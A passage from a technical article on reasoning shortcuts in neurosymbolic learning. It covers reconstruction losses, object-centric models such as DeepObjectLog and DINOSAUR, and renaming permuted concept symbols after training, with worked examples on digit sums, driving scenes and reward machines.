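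A perfect reconstruction would still include the pedestrian, but no decoder reconstructs photographs perfectly. A developer could give the pedestrian's pixels more weight, but each pixel would need a weight of 199 for the pedestrian to count as much as the rest of the frame, and the program would have to identify those pixels.

Photographs also make leakage harder to prevent. Twenty-one yes-or-no symbols hold at most 21 bits, so the style variables have to hold nearly everything else in a street scene, from the parked cars to the texture of the road. A style code that large can also encode the pedestrian, while a much smaller one would probably lose small objects first.

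### The driving task

BDD-OIA consists of dashcam frames with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. The rules link concepts to actions and to each other. For example, the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle, and a car that must stop may not move forward. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues used only DeepProbLog here, because it was the only one of their three designs that guarantees compliance with the rules. They tested an entropy penalty and concept labels, but not reconstruction.

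| Added to DeepProbLog | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Concept labels raised concept F1 by 21 points and lowered label F1 by 3. A concept F1 of about 60 may be close to the limit for this extractor and these annotations, since an extractor trained on concept labels alone reached 60.3. The annotations are poor in places, and in many frames where a left turn is possible, they mark the concepts it requires as absent.

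Without concept labels, the model merged many situations, and for some actions it predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was. Reconstruction is meant to prevent this, so the task would have been a useful test. A decoder could have tried to reconstruct the features that the extractor received from a pretrained object detector, rather than pixels.

### The overview's verdict

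In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical for such scenes because a model would have to isolate a pedestrian from the background to rebuild it. They argue that raw pixels alone do not allow this, so the model would need extra information such as bounding boxes or segmentation masks.

A decoder can redraw a whole frame without isolating any object, but cropping the image around the pedestrian would solve the area problem. If the pedestrian fills half of the crop, its share of the pixels rises from 0.5 to 50 per cent. Such crops are hard to get because hand-drawn boxes are seldom available and, according to the overview, boxes from detection tools add noise. Common detectors also label the objects they find, so a developer with a reliable pedestrian detector already has a source of concept labels and needs reconstruction much less.

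The overview also tabulates how well remedies have worked on four kinds of task: digits, driving, Kandinsky patterns (puzzles with coloured shapes) and CLEVR (a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple solid objects). The table below gives seven of the overview's ten rows.

| Remedy | Digits | Kandinsky | CLEVR | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | works | works | works | fails |
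| Prototypes | works | works | works | fails |
| Several tasks at once | works | untested | untested | untested |
| Entropy | untested | untested | untested | fails |
| Reconstruction | works | untested | untested | untested |
| Contrastive learning | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Processing objects separately | untested | fails | untested | untested |

"Works" stands for a tick, which the legend defines as preventing all reasoning shortcuts. The tick cannot be right for reconstruction, because the overview's own text gives a permutation that reconstruction cannot exclude, and on EvenOdd the penalty alone left concept F1 near zero. The error is in both the journal article of July and the preprint of August 2026, which have the same marks. "Untested" is also wrong for two of the digit entries, because the 2023 study tried both entropy and separate processing on digits. The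 table is more useful as a record of missing experiments, which for reconstruction are those on all tasks beyond digits.

### Rebuilding separate objects

Object-centric models are designed to find objects without bounding-box labels. A common design, Slot Attention, divides the image among a fixed number of vectors called slots. The decoder renders each slot separately and combines the resulting images.

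*Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (Colamonaco, Debot and Marra, 2025) presents DeepObjectLog, a model that connects slots to logical rules. In the main test, each image shows up to three handwritten digits, and the only label is their sum. The model has to infer how many digits there are, where they are and what they are. For each slot, it predicts the probability that the slot holds an object and the probability of each of the ten digits. ProbLog then computes the probability of the correct sum, as in VAEL.

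The model was trained with and without reconstruction. Symbol accuracy here is the share of images for which the model gets every slot right.

| | Sums, familiar combinations | Sums, new combinations | Symbols, familiar combinations | Symbols, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reconstruction | 95.8% | 89.6% | 64.6% | 52.2% |
| With reconstruction | 94.3% | 90.0% | 85.2% | 65.5% |

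On familiar combinations, reconstruction improved symbol accuracy by 20 points and hardly changed sum accuracy. Assuming that correct symbols always give the correct sum, the share of images with a correct sum but wrong symbols fell from 31 to 9 per cent. The gain on new combinations is less certain, because the result without reconstruction had a standard deviation of 11.6 points.

This result is much better than what reconstruction alone achieved on EvenOdd, but Proposition 6 does not explain it, because DeepObjectLog's decoder reconstructs the image from the slot vectors and does not receive the digit symbols. Reconstruction probably improves the result by helping the model find the objects. A 0 adds nothing to the sum, so the total is still correct if the model mistakes a 0 for empty background, but the decoder has to draw it. Colamonaco and colleagues give the same explanation for why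 their model recognises zeros. Among images of three random digits, 27 per cent contain at least one 0, so missed zeros alone could account for a large part of the gap. The task also leaves little doubt about which symbol stands for which digit, since an image with a single digit has that digit as its label.

In a second test, with playing cards of five ranks, the model still often gave the ranks the wrong names. The rules for poker hands depended only on whether cards had the same rank, so any permutation of the ranks satisfied them. The model classified 97.9 per cent of the hands correctly but scored only 32.0 per cent on symbols. Adding object labels for 1 per cent of the training set raised the symbol score to 99.6 per cent.

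Colamonaco and colleagues also used CLEVR, labelling pairs of images with the total number of objects. The model counted the objects in each image correctly 96.3 per cent of the time, but it had no symbols for shape or colour. The symbols that usually matter in CLEVR therefore remain untested.

Reasoning about scenes with many objects is also slow. With ten objects, exact reasoning in DeepObjectLog fell below one batch of images per second, but replacing it with a neural approximation raised the speed to 4.3 batches per second.

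### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

Separate slots do not remove the area problem, because the loss still covers the whole image. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) tested Slot Attention on MOVi-C, a set of synthetic scenes with realistic scanned objects in front of detailed backgrounds. On a measure of how well the objects' pixels were grouped, where 100 is perfect, Slot Attention with pixel reconstruction scored 43.8, the same as dividing every image into regular blocks regardless of its content.

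The researchers suspect that a model can reduce pixel error quickly by matching colours, which identifies objects only if each has its own colour. Their model, DINOSAUR, instead rebuilds the output of DINO, a network pretrained on unlabelled photographs. DINO represents each image patch as a list of numbers, and these lists tend to be similar within an object. With this target, the score on MOVi-C rose to 68.6. The target seems to matter more than the encoder. Slot Attention with a pretrained encoder still found no meaningful objects in photographs when it rebuilt pixels, while DINOSAUR worked about equally well with an encoder trained from scratch.

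Reconstructing features instead of pixels reduces the sky's influence on the loss, since its patches probably all have similar features that are easy to predict. But an object's influence still depends on how many patches it covers. DINOSAUR divides some images into 14 × 14 = 196 patches, so an object that covers 0.5 per cent of the image fills about one of them.

Results on KITTI, a collection of city driving videos, suggest that this is a real limitation. DINOSAUR scored 70.3 on a measure of pixel grouping that gives large objects the most weight. It scored only 19.4 on mean best overlap, which compares each true object with the predicted region that fits it best and weights all objects equally. Seitzer and colleagues found that the model captured large foreground objects, mainly cars, but grouped the many small background objects with things such as houses. A distant pedestrian could be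 grouped with its surroundings in the same way.

The type of decoder matters too. With one type, DINOSAUR tended to put several objects of the same kind in a photograph into one slot. This wouldn't affect a rule that stops the car for any pedestrian, but it could cause errors in a rule that counts objects.

Seitzer and colleagues did not connect DINOSAUR's slots to rules, but Colamonaco and colleagues did, by building DeepObjectLog on top of it. They applied the model to COCOLogic, a set of photographs in ten classes defined by which objects appear and how many. The model learned some correct concepts without any object labels, and its label accuracy was similar to that of DINOSAUR with an ordinary classifier. However, they compared training with and without reconstruction only on the digit scenes, so these results do not show how much reconstructing features improves symbols in photographs.

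### Rebuilding hidden regions

Another approach hides part of the image and trains the model to fill it in. In *Learning Explicit Object-Centric Representations with Vision Transformers* (2022), the encoder receives only the visible patches, and the decoder has to reconstruct every patch, including the hidden ones, from the slots. If a pedestrian fits inside one hidden patch, the slots contain no information about the pedestrian, and the decoder can only predict that patch from its surroundings.

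*Does Attention-Guided Masking Really Help Object Discovery in Object-Centric Learning?* (2026) examines a design that hides patches from the decoder instead. The slots can still represent the pedestrian, and the decoder needs them to reconstruct the hidden patches. With random hiding, one patch in 196 still accounts for 0.5 per cent of the loss on average. Attention-guided masking more often hides patches whose assignment to slots is uncertain. If it hid the pedestrian's patch three times as often as any other, that share would rise to about 1.5 per cent, but it would not rise if the model assigned the pedestrian to the background with high confidence.

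Filling in hidden patches can also serve as pretraining. DINOSAUR's grouping score on everyday photographs fell from 40.9 to 37.7 when Seitzer and colleagues replaced DINO's features with those of a network pretrained this way. All of this work aims to find objects, but a model that outlines a pedestrian perfectly can still assign it the wrong symbol, such as "red light".

### Concepts without a distinct appearance

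Some concepts would be hard to ground through reconstruction even if a model found every object, because they lack distinct visual features. For example, a rule that lets an ambulance ignore red lights in an emergency needs a symbol for "emergency", but the street can look the same whether or not there is one. A decoder can then redraw the image perfectly whatever value the symbol has, as it can with a handwritten digit that could equally be a 4 or a 9.

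In the opposite case, one concept covers many different appearances. "Obstacle" may mean a fallen tree, a cardboard box or a stopped lorry. The type of obstacle does not affect the decision to stop, but the decoder needs it to draw the scene. If the style variables do not encode the type, the extractor may encode it in a symbol that the rules do not constrain. Misusing a symbol in this way for a lorry that fills a tenth of the frame reduces the reconstruction loss much more than using one correctly for the distant pedestrian.

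## Renaming permuted symbols after training

If a model keeps all objects distinct and only mixes up their names, a person can correct the names after training. For example, an extractor that outputs "8" for every image of a 3 still recognises 3s. It would then matter much less that reconstruction cannot remove permutations. For models that merge concepts, Marconato and colleagues recommend in their 2026 overview discouraging merging during training and then renaming the symbols.

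This only works if each symbol really corresponds to one true value, and if someone does the renaming before the wrong names cause trouble.

### Wrong sums on new pairs

A permutation can give wrong answers even under the original rule. On MNIST-EvenOdd, perfect reconstruction of single digits leaves one shortcut, which raises the digits 0 to 4 by five and lowers the digits 5 to 9 by five. The sum of a pair stays correct only if the pair contains one digit from each group.

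All 16 training pairs have one digit below 5 and one digit of 5 or above. The model reads the smaller digit as five too high and the larger as five too low, so the errors cancel and it gets every training sum right. Only 50 of the 100 ordered pairs (5 × 5 × 2) are like this. For the other 50, the answer is off by ten. For example, the model computes 2 + 2 as 7 + 7 = 14, and 7 + 8 as 2 + 3 = 5.

New labelled sums would therefore expose the add-5 shortcut, but new driving decisions under the same rule would never expose a swap of pedestrians and red lights.

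### Matching symbols to digits

Renaming does not require any retraining:

1. Collect a few images whose digits are known and run the extractor on them.
2. Count how often each digit receives each symbol.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of symbols and digits that agrees with the most images.
4. Insert this pairing as a lookup table between the extractor and the rule.

The pairing has to be one-to-one because extractors make mistakes. Suppose an extractor labels ten images of a 4 as "8" six times and "3" four times, and ten images of a 9 as "8" nine times and "3" once. If each digit were paired with its most frequent label, both would be paired with "8". Pairing 4 with "3" and 9 with "8" matches the labels of 13 images, while the reverse matches only 7. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the best pairing without trying every possible one.

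If the extractor makes no mistakes, labelling one image of each of nine digits is enough to name all ten symbols, since the tenth name follows by elimination. A developer who picks images at random needs to label about 19 on average to see nine different digits.

A fixed rule reduces this number, because the renamed symbols must still give the right training sums. On EvenOdd, one labelled image is enough to choose between the two assignments that remain after perfect single-digit reconstruction. If an image of a 4 receives "4", all the names are right, and if it receives "9", all of them are off by five. Any other symbol means the extractor misread the image or the model has learned something else.

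For the car, a developer can tell whether the names are swapped only from a frame that shows either a pedestrian or a red light, but not both. With the frequencies assumed earlier, 34 per cent of frames do, so the developer would need to label about three random frames on average.

### Why renaming cannot undo a merge

A lookup table cannot separate two digits that share a symbol. Unlike the add-5 shortcut, the earlier EvenOdd shortcut uses only the symbols "3", "5" and "7". One of the best possible matchings renames these to "0", "2" and "4".

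| | Add-5 permutation | Three-symbol merging |
|---|---|---|
| Concept F1 before renaming | 0 | 0 |
| Concept F1 after renaming | 100 | 15 |
| Correct training pairs before renaming | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Correct training pairs after renaming | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Correct pairs overall before renaming | 50 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Correct pairs overall after renaming | 100 of 100 | 9 of 100 |

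(These figures are calculations that assume equally common digits and no misread images.)

Renaming makes the permuted model perfect. It makes the merged model worse at addition, because the old names, though wrong, fitted the training sums. For example, the merged model used to label images of 0 and 6 both as 3, which gave the correct sum of 6, but after renaming it labels both as 0 and the sum becomes 0.

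Preventing merges is therefore worthwhile even when concept F1 stays at zero, because one labelled image could repair the permuted model, while the merged model needs retraining. So far this advantage of reconstruction is mostly theoretical. The EvenOdd models in the replication still used only three symbols with the penalty, so renaming could have given at most three digits their correct names.

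The labelled images also help detect merging. If images of two different digits keep receiving the same symbol, the developer knows that renaming will fail.

### When the model also learns the rule

If a model's rule is fixed, the symbol "4" has to behave like the number 4. Other models learn the rule along with the symbols, such as the system in *Deep Symbolic Learning* (2022), which also creates its own symbols. Such a model can use "8" for the digit 3 without making any mistake, as long as its rule treats "8" as a three.

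Bortolotti and colleagues show this in a concept bottleneck model that learned MNIST-Addition. In its addition table, "0" plus "0" was 8 and "7" plus "7" was 0, because "0" stood for the digit 4 and "7" for the digit 0. When the researchers renamed the symbols and rearranged the table to match, they got the ordinary addition table. A developer who knew that the rule was addition could rename these symbols without labelled digits, since each symbol stands for half of its sum with itself.

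A learned rule has to change along with the symbols, because renaming only the extractor's output would make the sums wrong. If the rule is fixed, the output is the only thing to rename.

The paper defines when renaming is enough. A model has the intended semantics if

α = ψ ∘ P and β = β* ∘ P⁻¹ ∘ ψ⁻¹

Here α maps true concepts to learned ones, β is the learned rule, and β* is the true rule. P reorders the concepts, and ψ recodes the values of each concept separately and reversibly. The learned rule undoes both changes and then applies the true rule.

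### Joint reasoning shortcuts

A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the training labels as well as possible but lacks the intended semantics. Its concepts, its rule, or both may be wrong.

In the paper's main example, the model has to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain every pair except those with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can encode odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtract the second code from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but for an unseen pair such as 2 and 3 it gives −1, which is not a possible label.

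Learning the rule greatly increases the number of solutions. For a version with only a few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts when the parity rule is fixed and about 100,000 when it is learned. A direct count for the digits 0 to 3, with one shared extractor and all 16 pairs in training, gives 31 and 55,296, about half as many in each case. Most of the 55,296 differ only in table entries that the model never uses, and removing these duplicates leaves 60.

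All 60 joint shortcuts give the same symbol to different digits. If the four digits must have distinct symbols, only 24 assignments are possible, and the training data determine the rule for each. Renaming the symbols makes every one of these assignments correct. In theory, perfect reconstruction therefore removes all the joint shortcuts in this task. When the parity rule is fixed, it leaves seven shortcuts, all of them permutations.

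This result holds only if the extractor processes each digit separately. In three-bit parity, an extractor that sees all the bits at once can assign distinct codes to the eight inputs in 8! = 40,320 ways, and a learned rule can produce the correct parity from any of them. Only 3! × 2³ = 48 of these assignments just reorder or flip the bits. In the rest, at least one symbol depends on several bits, so renaming individual symbols does not recover the original bits.

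Renaming also needs complete training data. If pairs with an even first digit and an odd second digit are missing, nothing determines the rule for those pairs, even when the extractor recognises every digit. In an experiment on this task, a concept bottleneck model had a label F1 of 1% on the missing pairs. Training on concept labels raised it to 40%, and adding examples that link true digits to the right answer raised it to 97%.

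### What the identifiability theorem guarantees

These counts cover only definite assignments, but the paper's main theorem extends the conclusion to uncertain models. If no definite joint shortcut fits the training data, every model that attains the best possible likelihood has the intended semantics. The theorem assumes that the image determines the true concepts and that those concepts determine the label.

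It also requires a property called extremality. When a model divides its probability between two concept vectors that lead to different labels, it must be less certain of its answer than it would be using only the vector that gives the more certain answer. DeepProbLog satisfies this condition because it adds up the probabilities of the concept vectors that lead to each label. If it gives an odd-sum pair and an even-sum pair a probability of one half each, the labels "odd" and "even" also each have a probability of one half.

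The theorem does not provide a way to get rid of shortcuts. For that, Bortolotti and colleagues consider the familiar remedies, including reconstruction.

### Testing reconstruction with learned rules

They trained the concept bottleneck model on the parity of two digits, with all hundred pairs in the data and an extractor that processes each digit separately. Adding the penalty did not improve the concepts or the rule, although by the argument above, perfect reconstruction should have been enough for renaming to work. Entropy and contrastive learning did not improve them either, nor did combining all three remedies, but contrastive learning did reduce merging.

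The paper plots these results without listing the scores. It reports a reconstruction weight of 0.01, which is below the smallest value in its stated search range, so the penalty may have been too weak to have an effect. The decoder also received style variables, which could have encoded the digit. The paper does not repeat the reconstruction test on its other tasks.

The only scores for a model with reconstruction are for a self-explaining neural network (SENN), whose rule can change from one input to the next. The table compares it with two models without a decoder.

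| Model on digit parity | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Concept collapse | Rule F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENN, with reconstruction | 99 | 49 | 0.01 | 53 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 90 | 9 | 0.66 | 54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 94 | 7 | 0.80 | 52 |

Rule F1 measures how well the learned rule works when it receives the true digits, labelled with the model's own names. The concept scores already include the best one-to-one renaming, which the researchers found using annotations for the whole test set, so a low concept score means that renaming has failed.

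Deep Symbolic Learning used only two symbols and scored 7 after renaming, the same score a model would get if it only sorted digits into odd and even. SENN used nearly all ten symbols but scored only 49, so low collapse does not guarantee that renaming will work. A model can use every symbol and still assign several of them to the same digit, or several digits to the same symbol.

The researchers did not train SENN without a decoder, so it is unclear how much reconstruction contributed to its low collapse. In the main text, they attribute this to the flexible rule rather than to reconstruction, but an appendix caption suggests that both helped.

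### Swapped symbols in reinforcement learning

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) studies reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, in a grid world containing a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. The agent is given its task in symbolic form, such as "visit the pickaxe and the door", but is not told what either looks like. A network learns to assign one of five symbols to each observation, one for each item and one for an empty cell. Its only supervision is the sequence of rewards, which rise as the agent gets closer to completing the task.

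Agents trained this way earned nearly the same rewards as agents given the correct symbols from the start, especially when they observed their coordinates instead of images. They generally did much better than agents with a recurrent network and no symbolic knowledge of the task.

The task of visiting two items in any order allows 54 of the 3,125 possible assignments of five symbols, including the intended one. The two items can keep or swap their symbols, and each of the other three things can receive any of the three remaining symbols (2 × 3³ = 54). Across eight tasks, the number ranged from 4 to 54. Umili and colleagues call these numbers relatively low, but the 2026 overview calls them extremely high.

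Only 12 of the 54 assignments are one-to-one. The other 42 merge things that the task ignores, such as the gem and the lava, so the overview is not quite right that these shortcuts only rename concepts and never merge them. Its conclusion that they do not hurt performance on a single task still holds for the original task, because the agent can tell apart everything that affects its reward.

A new task can expose both swapped and merged symbols. An agent that has swapped the pickaxe and the door will visit them in the wrong order if the new task depends on order. One labelled image of the pickaxe would reveal the swap. An agent that has merged the gem and the lava cannot use its symbols to learn to collect one and avoid the other, and renaming the symbols will not help. Umili and colleagues did not measure how often agents swapped symbols or how well the symbols transferred, so the harm is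 a prediction rather than an experimental result.

### Labels for many concepts

With many concepts, a developer may also have to find out which output stands for which concept. This takes few labelled examples if each output depends on a single concept. Suppose that the outputs for the 21 yes-or-no concepts of BDD-OIA may be in any order, and that "yes" and "no" may be swapped. The developer can match the outputs to the concepts if no two concepts have the same or exactly opposite patterns of yeses and noes across the labelled frames. Counting opposite patterns as the same, five frames allow 16 patterns and six allow 32, so six well-chosen frames, or 126 individual annotations, could be enough. Real frames would probably separate the concepts less well, because some concepts are rare and others tend to occur together.

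Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove a similar result for noisy, mostly continuous concepts such as position or colour. Their method predicts each concept from all the learned variables, with a penalty that favours using only one. It then chooses the one-to-one matching with the largest total weight. For d concepts, the following number of labelled examples is sufficient:

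n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8pL) + 8L) / E², with L = log(d/δ)

σ is the noise level, p is the number of features computed from each variable, E is the required accuracy and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The factor c grows as the variables become more correlated. With p = 1 and δ = 0.05, going from 10 to 1,000 concepts multiplies the number of labelled examples required by only 1.8, if everything else stays the same. But every example needs a label for every concept, so the total number of labels still rises about 180-fold.

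The guarantee assumes that correlations between variables stay below 1/14 (about 0.07), which few real scenes would satisfy, but the method also worked with stronger correlations in the experiments. The table shows the percentage of variables that the method's linear version matched wrongly.

| Data and encoder | 10 examples | 20 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, DMS-VAE | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
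| Synthetic data, iVAE | 56 | 41 | 20 | 2 |
| Rendered 3D scenes, CITRIS-VAE | 49 | 34 | 3 | 0 |

The first two rows use the same data, so the difference comes from the encoder. Even with 10,000 examples and no matching errors, the poorly separated iVAE variables explained only 28 per cent of the variation in the true concepts, compared with 77 per cent for DMS-VAE.

The number of labels needed rises sharply when symbols depend on combinations of concepts. In three-bit parity with the fixed rule, three labelled inputs (000, 100 and 010) are enough to identify an assignment that only reorders or flips bits. If the model may have learned any assignment that perfect reconstruction allows, the developer needs labels for six of the eight inputs, because the lookup table has to cover whole concept vectors. For the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA, such a table could have more than two million rows.
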